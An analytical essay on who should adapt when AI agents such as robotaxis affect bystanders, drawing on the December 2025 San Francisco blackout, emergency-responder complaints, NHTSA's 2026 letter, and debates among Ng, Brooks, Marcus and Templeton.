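# Who should adapt when AI agents meet people who never chose to deal with them

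## People who meet AI systems without choosing to

AI systems often affect people other than those who use them. A driverless car carries a passenger who ordered it, but it shares the street with pedestrians, bus drivers and ambulance crews who did not. A program that shops online for its owner opens the pages of websites whose operators have never heard of that owner. These people are third parties, meaning that an AI system affects them although they are neither its user nor its deployer and did not agree to deal with it. The deployer is the company or person that puts the system to work and gains from it. Many of these systems, including driverless cars and shopping programs, are AI agents, which take actions in the world or online for someone with little step-by-step direction.

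When an AI system and people who never chose to deal with it get in each other's way, either the people can learn how the system behaves and work around it, or the deployer can change the system to suit them. The question of who should adapt became urgent in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights while hundreds of driverless cars were on the streets. Both the city and the company later had to account for what happened.

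### The San Francisco outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis there. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses these services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

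Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, the same rule that human drivers learn. In some cases, the software also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that the way is clear, and the car waits for the answer. This caused little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive faster than Waymo's roughly 70 remote workers, spread over Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, could answer them, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Answers slowed, and some cars sat at dark intersections. Three days later, in the blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining it to match the size of its fleet. The company added that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

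A check that takes a few seconds for one car creates a queue when hundreds of cars need it for the same reason. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Smith also suspected that if a company sorts and assigns these requests badly, delays can grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. It logged 1,593 stops that day in which a car could not proceed without outside help for two minutes or more. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars by hand. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some of the 829 cars stopped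 more than once.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, which the agency filed with the same commission for itself and the police, fire and emergency management departments. Staff identified 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m., when Waymo had stopped taking riders but its cars were still on the streets. Seven of the reports involved public transport vehicles stuck behind a Waymo. In at least four incidents, police officers, firefighters or ambulance workers recorded that they had moved a stalled car themselves. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold, with one employee on the line for 53 minutes.

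The fire department's records describe three incidents in which a Waymo blocked emergency vehicles. The first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for the units behind them. Elsewhere, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At a fire near Grant Avenue, a Waymo blocked an incoming unit even though the city had twice messaged driverless-car companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

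This evidence does not measure the harm precisely. The SFMTA conceded that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's, and that most of the day's 3,978 emergency calls (about 40% above the average) had nothing to do with driverless cars. It also argued that its counts are too low because crews respond to emergencies before they fill in reports. Waymo knew of only two cars that first responders had moved. The city could not check how long the stops lasted or where they happened because Waymo claims the detailed data is confidential.

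### What the city and the company said to each other

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's legislature, questioned both sides. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police officers had to help move Waymos out of the way at at least four intersections. Landymore, citing the news site SFGATE, reports in *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* that officers called the company, called a tow truck or moved the cars themselves. Carroll said that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" and that the city considered this untenable.

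"Absolutely we did not perform well," Sam Cooper, who works on Waymo's incident response, said of that day, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. His colleague Michael Magee had opened by citing an 88% reduction in San Francisco in crashes that cause serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers. If that figure holds, pedestrians benefit too, even if they never ride in a Waymo. But the figure only covers crashes, so it doesn't account for blocked ambulances.

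The sharpest exchange was about training. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked what Waymo was doing so that first responders could attend to people in a crisis. Cooper said Waymo had helped train 1,000 of the city's responders through an online programme. (Waymo (2024) had put the number trained at 1,765 in a letter to the city sixteen months earlier, so the two figures probably count different courses.) Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do the roadside assistance, and "you are just going to help us train them better to ...". He said he had heard little about how the company might take over some of the work.

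A Waymo spokesperson told SFGATE that first responders had asked for the ability to switch off the driving system and move a car, and that the company did not want this to become the default. According to SFCTA, both sides at the hearing agreed that the present arrangement relies too heavily on first responders, but they could not settle when it would change. Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote workers it has for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to answer faster. They did say that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to product director Chinmay Jain, cars with this information do not need to contact a remote worker at a dark traffic light.

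The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the outcome as "heard and filed", meaning the committee ordered nothing. It could have ordered little, because state agencies license driverless cars in California. Mahmood complained that the city cannot regulate them, and contrasted the 50 minutes on hold with the 30 seconds that new state rules allow.

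Similar incidents have continued. The day before the hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and the ambulance driver had to reverse out and find another route. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) described dozens of Waymos stranded in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which had run out of power and needed towing. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 when several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic.

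### Learning, acting and paying

Carroll and Cooper were partly discussing different problems, because a third party can bear several burdens and training affects only some of them.

One burden is learning how the system behaves. According to the SFMTA, a San Francisco firefighter who finds a driverless car in the way should first try hand signals. If those fail, the firefighter contacts the company through the speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company's staff cannot move the car remotely, they may release control of it so the firefighter can drive it away. That procedure covers only one company, and six held permits to test cars in California without a driver, according to the California Senate Transportation Committee's *Autonomous Vehicles in California* (2026). *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*, a guide from NACTO, an association of city transport officials,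 warns that company-led training may work today but will become overwhelming as more companies arrive, each with its own protocols. People outside the emergency services also have to learn. The guide advises cities to give fact sheets to anyone with a permit to close a lane, explaining how to mark the closure so that robotaxis can process it correctly.

People also have to accommodate the system when it turns up, as the firefighter at the substation, the dispatcher on hold and the ambulance driver reversing down a street in Austin all did. As Mahmood pointed out, training makes this work quicker but doesn't eliminate it, since a firefighter who knows the routine perfectly still has to leave the fire to carry it out.

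The last burden is absorbing the losses when things go wrong, whether in money, staff time, delay or injury. Smith wrote that first responders in San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. Waymo does pay where the city has set a fine. According to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026), the company's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, worth $957,008, or about $115 each. The city's filing on the outage, by contrast, records the minutes dispatchers spent on hold but mentions no charge for them.

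These burdens can fall on different parties, and shifting one need not shift the others. If Waymo reimbursed the city for every car a firefighter moves, firefighters would still have to move the cars. If it paid for all the training, responders would still have to spend hours on it. The blackout update is a different kind of remedy because Waymo pays for the engineering and, if the update works, people at a dark intersection have less to learn and do. Who ought to pay in the end is a question for theories of liability and fairness, which are covered later.

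### Consent, notice and exit

A robotaxi passenger agrees to the ride. California requires robotaxi companies to have a "notice and consent plan" for the passengers inside the car. Waymo argued that people riding in cars with only driver assistance, where a human must keep watching the road, should also receive notice and give consent before each trip.

It helps to distinguish notice, consent and exit. People have notice if someone has told them about the system or they can recognize it for what it is. They have consented if they agreed to deal with it and could have refused. They have exit if they can realistically avoid it without undue hardship. A Waymo passenger normally has all three and can take a bus instead. A San Francisco pedestrian has notice, since the cars are common and carry the company's name, but nobody asked the pedestrian to agree, and avoiding the cars would mean avoiding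 the streets. A firefighter who has taken Waymo's course has had more notice than almost anyone but has no exit. During the outage, the city advised residents to stay at home, which gave a partial exit to those who could do so, but ambulance crews had to go out.

In March 2026, Dillon Angulo told a California Senate committee that the public were "unwilling participants" in Tesla's testing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). A Tesla had hit him and killed Naibel Benavides Leon as the two stood at the side of a road in Florida. The car was not driverless, since a human was at the wheel using a driver-assistance system, but Angulo argued that this distinction means nothing to someone standing on the roadside.

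Nobody consents to human drivers either. Requiring every pedestrian's agreement would end all traffic, so societies let public authorities decide on everyone's behalf. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission grant the permits. But permission from the state is not the same as consent from the people affected, and San Francisco, whose staff did the work, has no permitting role, as SFCTA notes. A permit to operate also doesn't determine who should carry the burdens of the operation, so someone can think the state was right to allow robotaxis onto the streets and still think Waymo should be the one to move them.

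### Four groups and four answers

People in different positions face the same problem. First responders meet AI systems during urgent work, as the crew at the substation did. Pedestrians meet them while crossing a street. SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones* (2026) describes incidents that CNN collected from public records and videos, including some in which robotaxis allegedly failed to yield to people on foot. Website operators meet them as visitors, for example when an AI agent browses a small shop's pages to compare prices for a customer. Counterparties are the people who receive an AI agent's calls, messages or offers, such as a restaurant employee who answers the phone and finds a machine asking for a table.

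People have proposed four answers to the question of who should adjust. The first is that people learn how the machines behave and change their habits, procedures and streets to suit them. The second is that machines learn to read the ordinary signals people already use with one another, such as a raised hand, a siren, a traffic cone or the words "please stop". The third is that people and machines both learn interface conventions, which are agreed signals or formats made for dealing with machines. The fourth is that the people affected can override an AI system by stopping, moving or excluding it, whatever its task.

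## The case for people and streets adapting to machines

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, has made the most prominent case for asking people to adapt. In 2016 he was chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company developing driverless cars. That year he and a colleague, Yuanqing Lin, wrote an essay for *Wired* about changing roads and attitudes to suit such cars. Highways Magazine reported that they listed things the cars did badly, such as following a construction worker's hand gestures, telling the colour of a traffic light with the sun directly behind it, and slowing down as a precaution near children at an ice cream van. They thought it "not feasible" to make the cars drive like humans.

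They proposed modest changes to the surroundings instead. Construction workers could direct cars with wireless beacons or an app. Builders could file their plans early, so that operators had time to plan around the site. Ambulances and fire engines would need a clear way to communicate with the cars, since sirens and flashing lights suit human drivers. The cars should look distinctive so that other people expect something different, as they do when they see a "Student Driver" sign.

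Ng returned to the subject in 2018 in an open letter, *Self-driving cars are here*, which announced a service by the start-up Drive.ai in Frisco, Texas. His wife had co-founded the company and his venture fund had invested in it. Ng promised bright orange cars, a limited area of operation and education programmes for the public. He also asked local people to be "lawful in their use of public roads" and "considerate of self-driving cars". The dispute started with his later reply to a reporter for The Verge, who had asked whether the cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng said that many probably could, at a crossing, but that the industry should ask people to be lawful and considerate "rather than building AI to solve the pogo stick problem".

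### Why adaptation might be a fair request

People have changed their habits for new kinds of transport before, and Ng and Lin gave the example of the railway. People learned not to stand on the tracks, towns built crossings with bells and lights, and nobody blames the train when it kills a dog that ran onto the line. In return, the two wrote, people got a way of travelling that is far safer than the horse.

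Engineering machines to handle rare behaviour is also expensive. A fleet meets ordinary behaviour thousands of times a day, so developers have plenty of examples to learn from and test against. Rare behaviour comes in a great many kinds, and developers have few examples of each. Changing the surroundings can cheaply remove a whole class of these problems. If a construction worker holds a beacon, for example, a vehicle can receive a radio message instead of having to solve a difficult vision problem.

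Adaptation would help the companies, but to argue that bystanders should agree to it, Ng's side must also show that bystanders gain. If driverless cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, a pedestrian who walks to the crossing gets safer streets in return, and delaying the cars leads to avoidable injuries. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm than waiting for a much better system. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American highway safety officials, complained in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" human drivers' record.

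### Whether bystanders are safer

The newest comparison comes from Waymo. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven of their crashes injured a pedestrian. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same places.

Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. It estimates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. That correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for any one city. Even without it, the expected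 number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer.

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided an outside check on companies' studies of their own products. They read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised test cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

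| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes, against human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 7 with injuries, 93 expected | 1 police-reportable; 76% fewer per mile |
| Crashes with cyclists | 9 with injuries, 65 expected | 3 police-reportable; 19% more per mile |

The two studies agree closely on injury crashes as a whole, but the independent study had too little data to draw a conclusion about pedestrians. It recorded only one pedestrian crash, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more. Its cyclist result is just as uncertain. The claim that matters most for bystanders, that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, therefore rests mainly on Waymo's larger count. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars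 crash less often than people* (2026) also shows that the advantage varied by city, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

Driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure and complicates the comparison with human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several companies. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with a passenger inside, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Empty cars therefore distort injury comparisons in general, but they hardly affect the pedestrian figure, because an empty car hurts the person it hits just as much as a full one.

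Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do the same. If a stopped robotaxi causes two other drivers to collide, that crash isn't counted. Waymo also hasn't driven enough miles yet to compare deaths separately.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians. This strengthens Ng's case because bystanders do seem to benefit, but weakens it because Waymo did not make that benefit depend on the public learning new habits. In 2018, both Waymo and Uber told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted cars that could handle the world without relying on people to change. Pedestrians in San Francisco may have adjusted anyway, and neither study measures whether they did. Still, given the injury numbers, it is hard to conclude that pedestrians had to behave better before the cars could be safe around them.

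### Enveloping the street

The philosopher Luciano Floridi explains more generally why changing the surroundings works. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach, and factory engineers arrange that space to suit the robot. In a 2013 talk, *Enveloping the world*, Floridi argued that people are now doing this to their whole environment.

Floridi's simplest example is the dishwasher, which he describes as a robot that comes with its own envelope. It cannot recognize a plate or hold a sponge, but it doesn't need to, because its designers built a closed box where racks hold the plates and jets of water reach them. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's work, notes that the result looks the same as washing by hand, although the process is drastically different. A machine can succeed at a task without much intelligence if someone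 has prepared the place where it works.

Enveloping used to be confined to appliances and factories. Floridi argues that it has spread, so that in financial markets, for instance, machines can now read much of the relevant data. *AI will increasingly become normal feature* (Floridi, 2017) compares digital technologies to fish in water and describes people as "analog organisms" trying to adapt to a new habitat.

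Ng's beacons, advance construction plans and limited area of operation would all envelop a street, as would the fact sheets on lane closures that NACTO recommends. Floridi's account explains why an engineer would want these things, and also why doing this in public is odd. The owner of a dishwasher pays for the box it works in, and nobody has to live inside it. A street is full of people who bought nothing from the robotaxi company, and the company would like to make their behaviour predictable too. A city can't keep people away from the machines, as a factory can, without giving up some of its streets.

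### How jaywalking became an offence

American cities have reorganized their streets around a machine before, the car. Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia, describes the change in his book *Fighting Traffic*. "If you ask people today what a street is for, they will say cars," Norton said in an interview quoted in Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"*. A century earlier, he added, they would have said practically the opposite. Pedestrians could cross where they liked, and drivers were largely responsible for avoiding them.

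Cars killed many people in those streets, and one obvious remedy was to restrict the cars. In 1923, Cincinnati voters rejected a proposal to make owners fit a device that would hold their cars to 25 miles an hour, after car dealers campaigned against it. The industry preferred to restrict pedestrians. According to Norton's account in the Los Angeles Times, manufacturers lobbied hard in the early 1920s for laws against jaywalking, largely to head off strict speed limits and other rules that might have hurt sales. The word was an insult, since a "jay" was a country person who did not know how to behave in town.

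This history gives Ng's view some support. Within about a generation, a whole country learned to use its streets differently, and most people now regard the new habits as common sense. If people could learn to wait at the kerb for cars, they can probably learn a few new habits for robotaxis.

But in the same history, the companies that stood to gain worked to make pedestrians adapt so they could avoid changing their own product. Adaptation was not inevitable, since Cincinnati had another option on the ballot. The precedent shows that mass adaptation is possible, but leaves open whether it was the best way to save lives.

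Maya Pindeus, who runs a start-up that models pedestrian behaviour, gave the Los Angeles Times a more favourable precedent. Germany and Austria ran public awareness campaigns in the 1960s after a series of jaywalking deaths, and Pindeus credits such efforts with helping to cut pedestrian deaths in Germany from over 6,000 in 1970 to under 500 in 2016. Education may well have helped, but cars, roads and emergency medicine also changed over those 46 years, and the two totals don't show how much each contributed.

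A rule about where people may cross also affects who gets blamed when a car hits them. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona, away from a crosswalk. Streetsblog points out that she was technically crossing illegally. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software dismissed the reading as a probable false alarm while the backup driver watched a television programme on her phone. Herzberg might have lived if she had crossed elsewhere, but she didn't cause the software fault, and Streetsblog feared that a campaign for "lawful" walking would encourage people to blame her for it.

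### What Brooks, Marcus and Templeton replied

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at MIT, was the harshest critic. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, he refused to believe that Ng had made the pogo-stick remark and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". Brooks wrote that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, but that the cars would now do so only if everyone else changed. He argued that if asking people to behave were enough, governments could prevent a large share of road deaths today by asking drivers not to drink. He also complained that the people who would have to change were not the customers.

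As the joke about drunk drivers suggests, asking people to be lawful works only if they hear the request and comply, and the people who cause the rare, difficult situations are the least likely to do either. A car that is safe only around considerate people is therefore not safe enough for a public street. Brooks was less fair about responsibility, because Ng had written in his open letter that every company must ensure safety, and had offered education in addition to good engineering.

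Brooks also accepts more adaptation than his tone suggests. Replying to readers under the post, he wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, but that this would take decades. He was angry that companies had advertised cars that needed none of it. In an earlier essay, *Unexpected consequences of self driving cars*, he described how he gives way when a car approaches on a dark country road, climbing into the bushes if necessary, because he can't tell whether the driver has seen him. He argued that people and drivers in a city deal with each other socially, and that a driverless car would have to take part in that somehow.

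Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who studies human and artificial intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". He said that if driverless cars are safe only when completely separated from pedestrians and human drivers, the technology already exists as trains. Brooks similarly observed that driverless trains often run behind glass walls and doors. When a reader objected that London's Docklands Light Railway has open platforms, Brooks replied that a staff member on each train controls the doors.

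Marcus's comparison works against the most extreme version of Ng's proposal, in which the envelope closes and everyone else stays out, but Ng was asking for much less. Both men's arguments also look weaker now. In 2018, Marcus said that the AI such cars needed had not yet arrived. Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles among pedestrians on ordinary streets, without the separation that Marcus thought they might need or the effort to teach pedestrians good behaviour that Ng recommended.

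Brad Templeton, who has worked with Google's car project and the delivery-robot company Starship, takes a position between the two. In *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, he says that developers should not change the infrastructure, which he calls the first law of robocars. He argues that a car that needs special roads can drive only where someone has built them, that its makers have to wait for slow-moving governments, and that software improves faster than streets do. He makes an exception for cheap measures, such as an app in which construction crews log their work, provided the car can still manage when a crew forgets.

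Templeton is more willing to ask something of pedestrians. In *The dance between pedestrians and robocars*, he writes that driverless cars have an absolute duty to put pedestrians at no more risk than human drivers do, and should do better. But he expects pedestrians not to dart out from between parked vans, where no car could detect them in time.

At 30 miles an hour, a car covers 13.4 metres every second. If it reacts in a tenth of a second, roughly the figure Ng gives, and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it travels 1.3 metres before the brakes act and another 12.8 metres before it stops. It therefore cannot stop for someone who appears ten metres ahead, however well it predicts what people will do. At 20 miles an hour, the total falls from about 14 metres to less than 7, so the car stops in time.

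Physics therefore limits what the car can do at a given speed, but someone still has to choose the speed. Templeton argues that if every driverless car slowed to a crawl near anyone standing on the pavement, traffic would suffer badly and even pedestrians would not want it, since most of them also ride in vehicles. That argument is reasonable for a main road but weaker for a narrow street beside a school, where slowing down delays passengers by a few seconds and the people on foot are the least able to follow Templeton's advice.

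Templeton also worries that pedestrians will step in front of cautious cars on purpose. He suggests that passengers could send video of repeat offenders to the police, who could identify them by face recognition and issue tickets. He admits that this could produce a street that belongs only to cars, which is a serious objection given what happened in the 1920s.

### People who cannot adapt

All of these proposals assume that people on the street can change, but small children often can't. In the Los Angeles Times, Ng mentioned school buses as a case of successful adaptation, because people have learned that children may run out in front of one. But it was drivers who learned this, and they slow down because everyone accepts that a six-year-old may forget the rules. Templeton wants cars to keep their speed past adults who are standing still, but he allows for children, whom he calls "a different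 matter".

Teoh and colleagues mention that federal investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. One crash cannot show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around children, and the pedestrian figures do not separate children from adults. If the cars turn out to be safer for children, it will be because the cars can cope with childish behaviour.

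Blind pedestrians cannot see orange paint or messages on the outside of a car, so measures that give other people notice leave them out. They may also benefit greatly from riding in the same cars. When Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone in August 2026, Raul Gallegos of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed the independence it would give blind riders. A blind person can reasonably want both the ride and a street they can use without having to see the car.

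A person who meets a robot on the pavement may have no way to adapt to it. In the essay *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, described an early encounter with a delivery robot. She was crossing a road in Pittsburgh when a Starship robot blocked the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the traffic. Someone on foot could have stepped over the kerb beside it. Ackerman understood what the robot was and what it was doing, but that didn't help her while it stood on the ramp. According to Templeton, Starship's robots can call a remote operator in situations they cannot interpret. That may be good enough when the only problem is a late delivery, but a person waiting in the road needs the robot to move before the lights change.

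## The case for machines reading ordinary human signals

Someone standing on a kerb ramp will usually move if a person in a wheelchair says "excuse me". The case for making machines adapt starts from the idea that a delivery robot should move too. On this view, any system sent among people who did not ask for it should understand the signals they already use with one another and respond as a competent person in its position would.

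Understanding a signal doesn't always mean obeying it. A competent driver who sees a stranger waving cars through a red light knows what the wave means and stays put. Competent drivers also misread signals now and then, so a machine doesn't breach the norm with one mistake, but it does if it repeatedly makes mistakes that a competent driver would not. Companies can still add beacons, apps and other conventions made for machines, as long as nobody is harmed by not knowing them.

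### Grounds for the norm

A police officer can direct any vehicle with ordinary signals such as a raised hand, a flare or a traffic cone, without looking up the manufacturer's hotline number. The law also requires human drivers to obey many of these signals. In California, a driver who wilfully ignores a lawful signal from a uniformed officer commits an offence. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, an officer's instructions take precedence over traffic lights, road signs and the ordinary rules of the road. A car that cannot follow an officer's signals cannot do something that every licensed driver must be able to do.

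A person in an emergency also has no time to learn a new signal. Somebody who sees a child fall in front of a car will shout or throw up a hand without thinking. Training can prepare a fire crew for a particular company's cars, but it won't reach a tourist on the pavement.

The deployer decided to send the system out, picked the place and the hours, and could have waited until it was ready, while the pedestrian made none of those decisions. Even if pedestrians gain from safer cars, that benefit does not by itself determine who should do the learning. Because the deployer made these choices, it has the first responsibility to adapt. That doesn't rule out asking the public for a favour that takes little effort and brings a large gain.

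Adapting the machines also has a practical advantage, because one software update can reach a whole fleet. On 6 November 2026, Waymo finished an update that changed how its cars respond to people directing traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The recall it later filed appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, as Rivers (2026) noted in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A city that relies on training has to teach its responders one by one, and start again with each new recruit. The drawback of shared software is that when one car misreads a signal, the rest of the fleet would usually misread it too.

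### The fire chief's complaint

San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, demanded something like this norm in August 2023, shortly before California's Public Utilities Commission decided whether to allow more robotaxis in the city. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," she told a public meeting that week. Kerr reported for NPR in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* that the fire department had tracked 55 incidents in six months, including five in the previous week.

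Some cars had driven through yellow emergency tape, and others had blocked fire station driveways. Police had smashed windows to disable cars. When a car did not move, fire engines sometimes had to back up and take another road. Nicholson said that a fire can double in size in one minute, so blocking an engine could cause more harm to the people in the building and to her crews.

In police body-camera footage from a large fire that February, a Waymo with nobody inside approached the scene. An officer told it, "No, go back," which would have been enough for a human driver. The officer then planned to light a flare to keep the car from running over a water line, and a colleague described it inching towards a hose that firefighters had just filled. The officers eventually got the car into park and waited for Waymo to collect it.

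The count of 55 is limited evidence because it came from the fire department, which opposed the expansion, and Nicholson gave no comparable figure for human drivers, who also stop in front of fire stations and drift towards fires to look. Nearly 500 driverless cars were on the city's streets each day, so the total can't show that they got in the way more often than other cars. Prashanthi Rao Raman of Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, replied that its cars had driven over 3 million miles safely and that the vast majority of those miles went unnoticed. That reply addressed how often trouble occurs, but Nicholson was also complaining about what her crews had to do when it did. A firefighter can get most human drivers to move by shouting. The commission approved the expansion that week.

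### The regulator's letter of July 2026

Nearly three years later the complaint reached the federal government. Jonathan Morrison heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. On 8 July 2026 he wrote to the developers of driverless cars that the agency had identified "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. NHTSA (2026) described cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognize and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

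People put out the cones and flares on that list to tell drivers something. Smoke is also on the list, and a competent driver who sees it across the road slows down even though nobody sent it as a message. Morrison therefore expected the cars to recognize an emergency from whatever evidence the scene offers, not just from official signs. He did not list hand signals or speech, although San Francisco's firefighters are supposed to try hand signals first when a driverless car is in their way.

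Morrison called the inability to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use that term, which is defined in the international safety standard ISO 21448, for a design weakness that can create danger even when the sensors and software work as intended. Morrison did not cite the standard, but if he meant the term in this sense, a company cannot defend a car that drives into a fire scene by showing that every part was working. The developer would also have to fix the problem, since training firefighters does not change a car's design.

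He also denied that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases", the engineers' term for unusual situations at the limits of what a system has to handle. This undercuts the economic argument for asking people to adapt, which applies only to rare situations, perhaps including Ng's pedestrian on a pogo stick. One driver might come upon a fire scene every few years, but hundreds of robotaxis are on the road all day in a city where dispatchers handle about 2,800 emergency calls on an average day, judging from the figures for the power cut. Many of those calls never affect traffic, but the fleet will keep encountering the ones that do.

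The letter had no binding force. In *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a briefing for the law firm Holland & Knight, Fischer (2026) pointed out that NHTSA had named no company and set no performance standard. But Morrison said the agency would keep using its enforcement powers against developers who failed to address significant safety concerns. He reminded them that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail.

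### After the meetings

Morrison promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. On 30 July the agency announced a package of measures, mostly intended to speed up deployment. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists among them the first update since 2017 to the agency's technical guidance for driverless cars. Interactions with emergency responders are one of the update's main topics. The agency did not mention the meetings in that announcement or report what the companies had proposed.

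NHTSA's press release about the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, already listed the drafting of new guidance among the agency's achievements, so the meetings should not be credited with it. The guidance will not be mandatory, but it would indicate what the agency considers an unreasonable risk, which could inform its investigations, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

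The same package included a three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards body to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety objected that this should not replace binding federal rules, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how driverless cars must support responders' work. Fischer read the bill as an attempt to turn the agency's informal pressure into law.

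Morrison's list left out hand signals, but in November Waymo filed a recall to make its cars respond better when police or other emergency workers direct traffic at an intersection. The recall followed a collision, so the letter may not have prompted it. A company can accept that its cars should read a signal, try to make them do so, and still fall short. On the day it filed that recall, Waymo filed another because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving there. It had no finished remedy for that problem and had taken its cars off freeways in the meantime. NHTSA was also asking whether an earlier Waymo update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix.

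### Reading an officer's raised palm

To respond properly to a signal, a system has to perceive it, infer what it means, judge whether the sender has the authority to give it, and then act. Any of these steps can fail, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which one did.

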